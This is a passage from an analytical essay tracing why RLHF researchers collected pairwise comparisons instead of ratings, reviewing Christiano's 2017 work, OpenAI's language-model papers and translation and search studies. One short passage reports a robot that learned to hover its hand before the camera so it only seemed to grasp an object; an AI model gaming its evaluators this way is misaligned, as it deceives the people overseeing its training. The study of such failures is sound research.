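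Christiano and colleagues made one important change to the formula. They assumed that on 10% of questions the labeler answers at random, which replaces the probability P with

P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.05

They made the adjustment because people make some mistakes no matter how obvious the right answer is. Suppose the model scores A ten points above B, and a contractor presses the wrong key. Under the original formula, the loss for that answer is 10, and it grows with the gap, so a single slip on an easy pair could outweigh many careful answers. With the adjustment, the loss for one answer cannot exceed 3.0.

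The 10% is the paper's only figure for how reliable people are, and the researchers assumed it instead of measuring it. It implies that two people would agree about 90% of the time on the most obvious pairs and less often on the rest.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, as in any Bradley-Terry model. Both clips have the same number of time steps, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes neither the predicted preference probabilities nor the loss. The researchers normalized the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation before training the agent on them. The missing zero point doesn't matter if all episodes are equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to every behavior's total reward. The researchers had removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because an episode that ends when a robot falls over reveals part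 of the goal.

Labeling continued while the agent learned. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent and the rest from later stages. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the agent sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

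With 700 human answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran the method with answers from a program that knew the true reward and always chose the clip with more of it. On most robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Human answers worked better than the program's for a robot called Ant. People had been told to prefer clips where it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer program answers.

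The Atari gap is the closest the paper comes to evidence about human consistency. Christiano and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the gap may come from labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate labels on a few situations. They did not separate these causes. They also did not train an agent on human ratings, so the paper does not show whether ratings would have produced a larger gap.

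### The stated reason

Christiano and colleagues explain why they used comparisons in the section that tests their method with parts removed. Their "main motivation" was that they had found people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, above all on the robotics tasks and for the new behaviors.

The preprint and the conference version give this reason in the same words, but they differ on some related points:

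| Content | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of comparisons as the main motivation | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons easier "in some domains" and equally useful | Yes | No |
| Inconsistency between contractors as a possible problem | Yes | No |
| Measurement of how consistently people compare or score | No | No |
| Citation of a study that tested ratings against comparisons | No | No |

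The preprint's bibliography has 45 entries, mostly on reinforcement learning, robotics and imitation. It includes classic works on how to model choices, but no experiments on human judgment from search, translation or crowdsourcing.

The phrase "we found" suggests that the researchers tried asking for scores, but they don't report who gave the scores, what scale the labelers used, how many clips they judged, or how often they contradicted themselves. For the new behaviors, the researchers were the only labelers, so that part of the observation probably reflects their own experience. The observation is a reasonable basis for designing a system, but it is much weaker evidence than even the six-person Microsoft study.

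Repeating 5% of the questions for one Atari game would have provided a basic check of self-consistency, and would have added 275 comparisons, or about 20 minutes of work. A proper test would also need ratings of the same clips, converted into inferred preferences so that differences in calibration did not count against the ratings.

The preprint's claim that comparisons are "equally useful" also lacks direct support. The only relevant experiment used scores from a program, and comparisons did much better than those scores on the robotics tasks.

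OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, gives no reason for preferring comparisons to scores. It presents human feedback as a way to avoid writing reward functions, which may capture a goal badly. Its main example is a backflip, which took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and it produced a less elegant backflip. These points support using human feedback, but they would apply equally to ratings.

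OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. Absolute ratings would presumably not have prevented this, because a labeler who was fooled when comparing clips would also have given the clip a high rating. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

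### Training on perfect scores

The experiment with scores tested how label format affects learning. A program supplied the true total reward for each clip, and the reward model was trained to predict that number with a squared-error loss. For the usual method, the program used the same rewards to generate comparisons between clips. The robotics tests used 700 labels and averaged five runs, while the Atari tests used 5,500 labels and mostly averaged three.

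On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than absolute ratings. On Atari, the two methods gave significantly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think the robotics scores were hard to learn from because rewards vary so much in size. For example, suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 3 and 100. A network that predicts 90 for the best clip has a squared error of 100 on it. Reversing the other two, by predicting 3 and 1, adds only 8. Training will therefore concentrate on the exact size of the largest reward. With comparisons, predicting 90 instead of 100 adds almost nothing to the loss, because that clip's predicted total is still far above the others. Reversing the two weaker clips raises the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 2.13.

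In the Atari tests, the researchers clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only the reward's sign. This removed most of the variation in reward size, and comparisons no longer had an advantage. Human ratings from 1 to 10 also have a limited range, so the Atari result may be a better guide to how a reward model would handle them.

The program made no mistakes and never drifted, so the experiment can't show whether people are more consistent when comparing than when rating. The program computed its comparisons from exact scores, so by the data processing inequality they could not contain more information than the scores did. The comparisons did better on the robotics tasks because the loss made better use of them.

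Anyone with ratings could get the same effect by converting them to preferences before training. The 700 scored clips would have formed 244,650 pairs without further labeling. The robotics result is therefore a good argument for fitting a reward model to preferences, but it gives no reason to collect those preferences by asking people to compare clips.

### An earlier blog post

Christiano had already argued for comparisons in a blog post, *Optimizing with comparisons*, which most likely dates from 2015 or 2016. The copy on the website Arbital has no date, but Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that his first post on learning from human feedback appeared in 2015. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, he describes training a predictor of human preferences as something that "we could" do, so he must have written it before the team carried out the idea in 2017.

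Christiano begins by imagining himself as the labeler. He writes that giving an action a rating between 0 and 1 "feels really hard" because his opinion would depend on what the system can do and what else it could have done. He finds it much easier to say which of two actions is better. He offers this as introspection and cites no experiments.

The dependence on what the system can do would matter a great deal in the later experiments. A robot that manages one step looks impressive at the start of training and poor an hour later. A labeler who rates clips throughout training must either give the same step a lower score later on, which makes the ratings inconsistent, or keep to a scale fixed before anyone knew how good the robot would become. Comparing clips from the same stage avoids that choice, although the reward model must then infer how early clips relate to late ones.

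A second argument for comparisons is that ratings handle small improvements poorly. If two actions that differ slightly in quality get the same rating, the system gets no extra reward for choosing the better one. Ratings therefore have to reflect small differences, but they also have to be extremely consistent, or noise will hide those differences. If one action deserves a rating 0.01 higher than another, and a labeler's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, the better action will get the higher rating only 56% of the time.

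Christiano concludes that direct comparisons would avoid this unnecessary noise. That is true only if people don't compare two actions by mentally rating each one. Shah and colleagues had tested this premise on Mechanical Turk and found clear support for it in tasks with circles and piano notes, but little in other tasks.

The third argument applies to the early stages of training, when all the outputs would be "pretty bad". A labeler using a ten-point scale might give every one of them a 1, which would give the system no information about how to improve. A comparison can still identify the less bad output. The same problem of ties seems to explain much of the difference in the Microsoft study. Labelers could reduce it by using a finer scale or by rating outputs relative to the current standard. Comparisons can also produce ties. The 2017 instructions for a task in which a robot balances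 a pendulum told contractors to expect "a lot of ties" because the pendulum would often have fallen in both clips.

The post also addresses circular preferences, which the 2017 paper does not. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Christiano proposed treating the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom picks an action and wins if the labeler prefers it. With three actions in a circle, the best strategy is to choose each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A reward model with one score per clip can't represent a circle and would give all three the same score. The 2017 team adopted the post's question format and learned predictor, but not the game.

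### Did the labeler studies motivate the choice?

Neither version of the paper cites a study of labelers or reports a measure of agreement. If such studies had motivated the design, one would expect a citation or at least some trace of their methods, such as measuring agreement or analyzing when people declare ties. A footnote discusses ties, but only those declared by the program that stood in for a labeler on Atari games, where two clips often both earned no reward. Carterette and colleagues had not allowed ties, so that labelers could not avoid hard decisions. Christiano and colleagues offered both a tie and a "can't tell" option and did not explain why.

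The missing citation is weak evidence by itself. Researchers cite the work their method builds on, but seldom everything that shaped their opinions, and conference papers have little room. The idea that people compare more reliably than they rate was also familiar enough in machine learning for Nowak to put it on a slide in 2013. Reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues did not ask for evidence of it, so leaving out a reference did no obvious harm.

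The missing citation is only weak evidence that labeler studies had no influence. To use invented numbers, suppose that researchers influenced by such studies would cite one 30% of the time, and other researchers 5% of the time. If influence and no influence seemed equally likely at first, the missing citation would lower the probability of influence only from 50% to 42%.

The researchers' own explanation is stronger evidence that they weren't relying on published experiments. They gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons and based this on their own experience. They had no data for the claim, so citing such experiments would have strengthened it. They may still have read some of this research, but nothing in either version of the paper suggests that it guided them.

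### Influence from preference-based reinforcement learning

The 2017 paper draws much more clearly on earlier work on training agents. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour's group. The main change to the questions was that people compared short clips instead of whole runs. They estimate that this let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

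Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought it added little to earlier work. One called it a trivial extension, and the other objected that the method was too similar to research such as a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues. The conference listing for the Christiano paper includes the keyword "Ranking and Preference Learning". Specialists evidently saw asking for comparisons as an established technique.

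The labeler evidence could have reached the 2017 paper indirectly through earlier work, but only if the earlier researchers had relied on it. Akrour's and Wilson's groups mainly argued that behavior is hard to demonstrate, and they cited no tests of ratings against comparisons. Brochu and colleagues did make the argument about drifting scales in their 2007 graphics paper, but Christiano and colleagues cite only that group's 2010 follow-up on animation.

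The earlier work also doesn't explain why the team chose comparisons over scores, because some of it used comparisons and some used scores. The preprint cites TAMER, the 2014 paper by Daniel's group and the 2016 paper by El Asri's group, all of which learned from some kind of score.

In the blog post, Christiano proposed learning from comparisons without mentioning Akrour or Wilson. The only research paper he named was a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng, in a passage on imitation. He may have known the other papers and seen no need to mention them in an informal post. Or he may have arrived at comparisons on his own, and the team may then have taken the details of the method from people who had already used comparisons.

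### A common ancestor

Search research and reward modeling may resemble each other because both descend from the work of Thurstone, Bradley and Terry. The record fits this explanation well, since the two fields use the same mathematics and cite the same old papers but rarely each other. Christiano and colleagues name the Bradley-Terry model in the conference version of their paper. In the preprint they instead refer to a choice rule from the psychologists Luce and Shepard, which gives the same formula, and compare the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess. Shah's group had used Thurstone's version of the model in its theory of crowd work.

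The shared formula doesn't explain the choice of comparisons, however, because researchers need a way to turn comparisons into scores only once they have decided to collect them. Thurstone did argue that a generous mood affects both items alike, which is a reason to compare, but Christiano and colleagues don't cite him.

An engineer could also use the Bradley-Terry formula without knowing its history. Machine learning programs routinely use the same function, called softmax, to turn scores into probabilities, so an engineer who wanted to predict which of two clips a person would choose would probably arrive at the formula by default. The formula is also only half of the method. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls optimal control and reinforcement learning "the other root", which developed in parallel.

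### Independent rediscovery

The team seems to have rediscovered the advantage of comparisons. The researchers' main reason for using them is something they say they "found", and Christiano's earlier blog post argues for comparisons without citing sources, based on how he felt when he imagined doing the labeler's job.

The post's content also suggests that Christiano wasn't summarizing the labeler studies, since a summary would more likely have mentioned agreement or speed. His concern that a rating depends on what the system can do rarely arises in search evaluation, where the pages don't improve while the labeler works. Small improvements and uniformly bad early outputs are also problems of training.

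It is impossible to establish that the researchers came to their reason completely independently. Search researchers had been repeating the claim that comparing is easier since at least 2005, when Joachims and colleagues cited a textbook for it, and Christiano could have picked it up in conversation and forgotten where. People who already believe the claim may also be quicker to notice that comparing feels easier. It is more plausible that the researchers came to their reason mainly by thinking about the task and trying it, whatever they had heard before. They could also have taken the algorithm from preference-based reinforcement learning and the formula from the Bradley-Terry tradition. Together, these three explanations account for the record better than any one of them does alone.

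Christiano's 2023 recollection fits this account but does not explain why people compared clips instead of scoring them. He wrote that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and that he wanted to show otherwise so that people would start working on the harder problems that remained. He had considered using only feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

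## Ratings against comparisons in language-model feedback

In 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano applied reward modeling to language models. The team again asked labelers for comparisons, as did the projects that built on its work. An advantage that comparisons had for simulated robots might not carry over to text, because a summary takes longer to judge than a two-second robot clip and can be accurate but badly written, or well written but inaccurate.

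### Three projects at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs and picked the best. Showing four outputs instead of two let labelers judge more outputs for each original text they read.

A footnote gives the reason for not using ratings. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were "almost as useful", which implies that numbers would have been slightly more useful if people could have given them reliably. The footnote reports no figures and cites no study.

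Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers two summaries of a Reddit post. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many kinds of written requests. Labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, such as made-up facts. They then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings. Because the same people rated and ranked the same outputs, the researchers could have checked how well the ratings predicted the rankings, but they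 did not report this. The check would have favored agreement, since labelers ranked the outputs just after rating them.

A single ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons, but these are closely related, as they were in the translation workshop. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for each request together.

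| Project and question | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| | Researchers with labelers, positive style | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researchers with labelers, Reddit summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researchers with labelers | 77% | 0.54 |
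| | Labelers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, ranking | Screened labelers with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
| | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77% | 0.55 |

*Kappa calculated from the published agreement, assuming equally common answers and no ties.*

In the two later projects, agreement was between 72% and 77%, about the same as among the Microsoft search experts in 2008. Comparing text written by AI was apparently about as hard as comparing web pages.

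The largest change in the table is in labelers' agreement with researchers, where kappa rose from between 0.17 and 0.28 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Agreement among researchers stayed the same. Both projects used comparisons, but by the second the team had started to train its labelers, answer their questions in a chat room, give them regular feedback and dismiss the least reliable. The tasks and the number of options also changed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but training probably made more difference than any choice of format could have.

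Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the ordinary disagreement must therefore have come from things people could settle by talking, such as a missed error or different views of what mattered most, and asking for a comparison instead of a rating does not resolve these.

The 2019 project also showed that labelers can consistently prefer the wrong thing. They chose one model's summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, though that model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. The reward model learned this preference rather than the notion of quality the researchers had in mind.

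Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether labelers' preferences drifted over time. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same basic model and human-written ones, and labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that comparisons can be stable over a long project, but these labelers received regular feedback, and nobody tracked ratings in the same way.

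### The studies they cited

Stiennon and colleagues cited a 2019 paper by Li, Weston and Roller, on evaluating chatbots by comparing conversations, as evidence for choosing comparisons over ratings. That paper appeared two years after the first deep-learning reward models. Stiennon and colleagues did not cite the Microsoft study or the translation workshop's 2007 evaluation.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their approach to reward modeling had been developed in work on "learning to rank", which trains software to put search results in order. Their examples included Joachims's 2002 and 2005 papers on learning from clicks. The 2005 paper also claims that people make relative decisions more reliably than absolute ones, but Stiennon and colleagues cited it for the modeling technique, not for the choice of comparisons over ratings. These citations make an explicit link, in hindsight,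 between search research and reward modeling. They show that the team knew of the technique's history in search by 2020, but not when the team learned of it.

Ouyang and colleagues cited none of the earlier studies of judgment format from search or crowdsourcing. They did cite the translation workshop's report for 2015, when its labelers ranked translations, but as the source of a French-to-English test.

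In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2018 translation study as an example of using human evaluations as rewards. That study had tested ratings against comparisons for this purpose, and its results favored ratings. Ziegler and colleagues do not mention this result where they explain their own choice of feedback.

### A direct test on translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested which kind of feedback people could give most reliably and which kind was most useful for training a translation system. The researchers ran these tests because an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site had failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

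The researchers took 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations individually from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen others saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All were university students fluent in both languages, and they saw the original sentence but no reference translation. To measure self-consistency, the researchers repeated 200 translations in the rating task and the corresponding 100 pairs in the comparison task.

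They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can also count two ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

| Measure | Ratings | Standardized ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Self-consistency (mean alpha) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
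| Ease of the task, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | n/a | 5.7 |

Comparisons had no advantage over ratings in agreement between people. Standardizing each person's ratings, as Graham's group had done, made agreement slightly higher for ratings than for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants seemed more self-consistent when comparing, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.16). With only 30 participants, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Judging by the published standard deviations, the true difference in alpha could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.26. The pattern resembles the Microsoft study's results, where each labeler's preferences were almost perfectly transitive but different labelers often disagreed. Comparing may help people apply their own standards consistently without making those standards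 more alike.

Equal alphas also don't mean that the two formats gave equally reliable rankings, because the researchers used a different version of alpha for each. They had ratings for both translations in every pair but did not use those ratings to infer preferences.

Next, they trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. The ratings model learned to predict the average standardized rating, and the comparisons model used the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers tested both on 1,314 new translations by measuring the rank correlation between the predicted rewards and the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. The correlation was -0.22 for the ratings model and -0.13 for the comparisons model, where negative values are expected because better translations need fewer edits.

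Finally, Kreutzer and colleagues used the reward models to train the translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the model based on ratings and to 27.8 with the one based on comparisons. They concluded that ratings were easier to learn from.

The gap between scores and comparisons probably came mainly from how the two reward models used their data, rather than from human reliability. It was at least as large when a program supplied the feedback instead of people, with correlations of 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for comparisons. Because little human feedback was available, about four fifths of the training batches came from other translations that a program had scored, so the experiment mixes the effect of the feedback format with the effect of this extra material.

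This result is nearly the opposite of what Christiano's team found for robots in 2017, when comparisons generated by a program worked much better than exact scores. The robots' rewards varied enormously in size, which made them hard to predict, whereas the translation ratings were standardized and restricted to a range from 0 to 1. Much of either format's supposed advantage in training seems to depend on such details.

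In 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* still listed the choice between pairwise and five-point feedback as an open question. It also objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in OpenAI's language projects. That objection is slightly overstated, since OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers both report agreement. However, neither paper tested human comparisons against human ratings of the same texts.

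### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time. They collected feedback on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated each answer from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them before checking for agreement.

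| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the ratings gave a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the comparisons gave a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favored opposite answers | 14.2% |

*Calculated from the published table. The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

Ratings and comparisons gave opposite preferences for only 14% of the pairs. In the other mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other did not. Ties were common in the ratings partly because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few grades to separate them. Hui and Berberich had already found that people barely agree on when two documents are close enough to call equal, even within a single format.

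Even so, the formats agreed surprisingly little. They matched on 40.6% of pairs, but would have matched on 33% by chance given how often each answer occurred, which gives a kappa of only 0.11. When neither was a tie, inferred and direct preferences matched 66% of the time, compared with about nine times out of ten in the film and game studies.

The main difference is that in those studies the same person used both formats, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave each format to different people. Their mismatches therefore include ordinary disagreement about which answer is better, and their data suggest that this disagreement was large. Agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side declared a tie. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored by the same rule, was about the same at 63.1%.

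The two figures are not perfectly comparable. The test between formats compared the pooled judgments of two groups of three, which should agree better than one person's judgment does with a group's. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the format after all. A cleaner test would have two separate groups make the same comparisons and a third give ratings, then check whether the ratings agreed with the comparisons less than the two sets of comparisons agreed with each other.

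*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result as showing that preferences can be inconsistent between types of feedback. This describes the data reasonably well, but the data don't show that changing the question reverses most people's preferences.

Bansal and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people pay attention to different qualities in each format, but their examples conflict. In the abstract's example, people rated a dense answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the example discussed at length, people preferred the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when rating. Either could happen, but two conflicting examples don't establish a general tendency. The study also found that the formats conflicted more often on answers that were close in quality, which are also the pairs on which people disagree with each other.

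Another test suggests that seeing the answers together may matter as much as whether labelers are asked to rate or compare them. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers in view and converted them into preferences. These preferences disagreed with those inferred from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 cases, about as often as direct comparisons did. But again, there is no baseline for how often two sets of separate ratings would disagree with each other.

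Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the format used to evaluate a system favors a system trained on the same format. They trained two reward models and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new requests. People then judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model:

| System | Win rate when people compared | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
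| No reward model | 33.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers concluded that each evaluation format favored systems trained on the same format, but the evidence is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. With 553 requests, the 5.9-point difference in favor of comparisons is about two standard errors by a rough calculation, while the 0.7-point difference in favor of ratings could easily be due to chance. The training labels came from an AI model, GPT-3.5. There were 46,500 comparisons but only 24,600 ratings, and the comparisons cost four times as much to collect, so the experiment doesn't show which format gives a better system for the same money.

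Asking people which system is better may not settle whether ratings or comparisons make better feedback, because someone must also choose a format for that final judgment, and the choice could affect the answer.

Bansal and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had systematically compared the effects of collecting ratings and rankings. But the translation study had done so five years earlier, on a smaller scale, and search researchers had compared the formats fifteen years earlier. Bansal and colleagues cite neither the translation study nor the Microsoft study.

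### What a comparison leaves out

If two answers to a medical question are both dangerously wrong, a labeler comparing them can pick the less harmful one or declare a tie, but neither choice shows that both are bad. Kreutzer and colleagues noted this problem with ties in their translation task. Participants also said that it was hard to choose between similarly bad translations.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and each comparison is between two answers to the same request. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the best answer to one request is better than the worst answer to another.

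Developers usually fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their labelers. This shifts every score by the same constant, so it doesn't correct the level for individual requests. A neural network may still learn sensible levels, because similar answers to different requests tend to get similar scores, but the comparisons don't require it to.

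The missing level may do little harm in training, because raising the scores of all answers to a request by the same amount doesn't change which answer is best. It matters more if a developer wants to use the score to decide whether an answer is good enough to show to a user, or whether the system should decline to answer.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap from how often people choose each answer, which can be misleading. If 95% of labelers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to an otherwise identical one with it, the model will put the two answers 2.9 points apart. If only 60% prefer a correct legal argument to a subtly wrong one, because the other 40% miss the error, the gap will be 0.4. The spelling mistake counts seven times as much as the legal error. With a rating scale, labelers who noticed the legal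 error could give the wrong argument a very low grade, though the others would still miss it.

The nine-point confidence scale in the 2020 summarization project captured some of this detail, though the loss function used only which summary the labeler preferred. The researchers found that lower-confidence labels were less useful for training but still worth including. For each labeler, they also calculated the confidence level above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. Asking labelers how strong their preference is therefore brings back the problem of calibration, as the "definitely" buttons did in the Microsoft study.

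Projects also differ in how they treat ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to declare ties between outputs of similar quality, but dropped those ties before training the reward model, which lost the information that the outputs were close. Counting a tie as half a vote for each output, as the 2017 team did, would have pushed the two outputs' scores together.

Ratings fill some of these gaps when developers evaluate a finished system. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare summaries and also to rate them from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The best model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for human-written ones. The ratings also showed that the model's largest improvement over ordinary training was in coverage, which a single choice between two summaries would not have revealed.

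### Current practice and other kinds of feedback

Lambert reports that most developers now train on comparisons. All three OpenAI papers suggest going beyond comparisons, but none suggests returning to ratings. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is most serious may choose different summaries, yet each may accept that the other has found a real fault. The later papers mention edits, explanations and written criticism. Ouyang and colleagues state that comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient kind of feedback.

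Another approach is to split the judgment into parts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 proposal to give labelers several written rules and collect a separate preference for each, so they would not have to weigh, for example, accuracy against politeness in a single choice. Translation evaluation has moved in a similar direction, with labelers marking individual errors before they give a score.

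AI systems now do some of this judging, so the choice of format matters for them too. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons matched in only 42% of 42,000 cases, about the same as for people, though that model is now several generations old. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, had 15 software and data specialists set criteria for AI judges. The specialists preferred ratings when they wanted clarity and control, and comparisons when the criteria were subjective. This finding is about users' preferences, not the accuracy of either format. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, tested AI judges on search relevance using yes-or-no labels, grades, pairwise preferences and checklists of facts. They point out that methods that once took too much human labor are now feasible, which weakens the old objection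 that comparing documents in pairs requires too many judgments.
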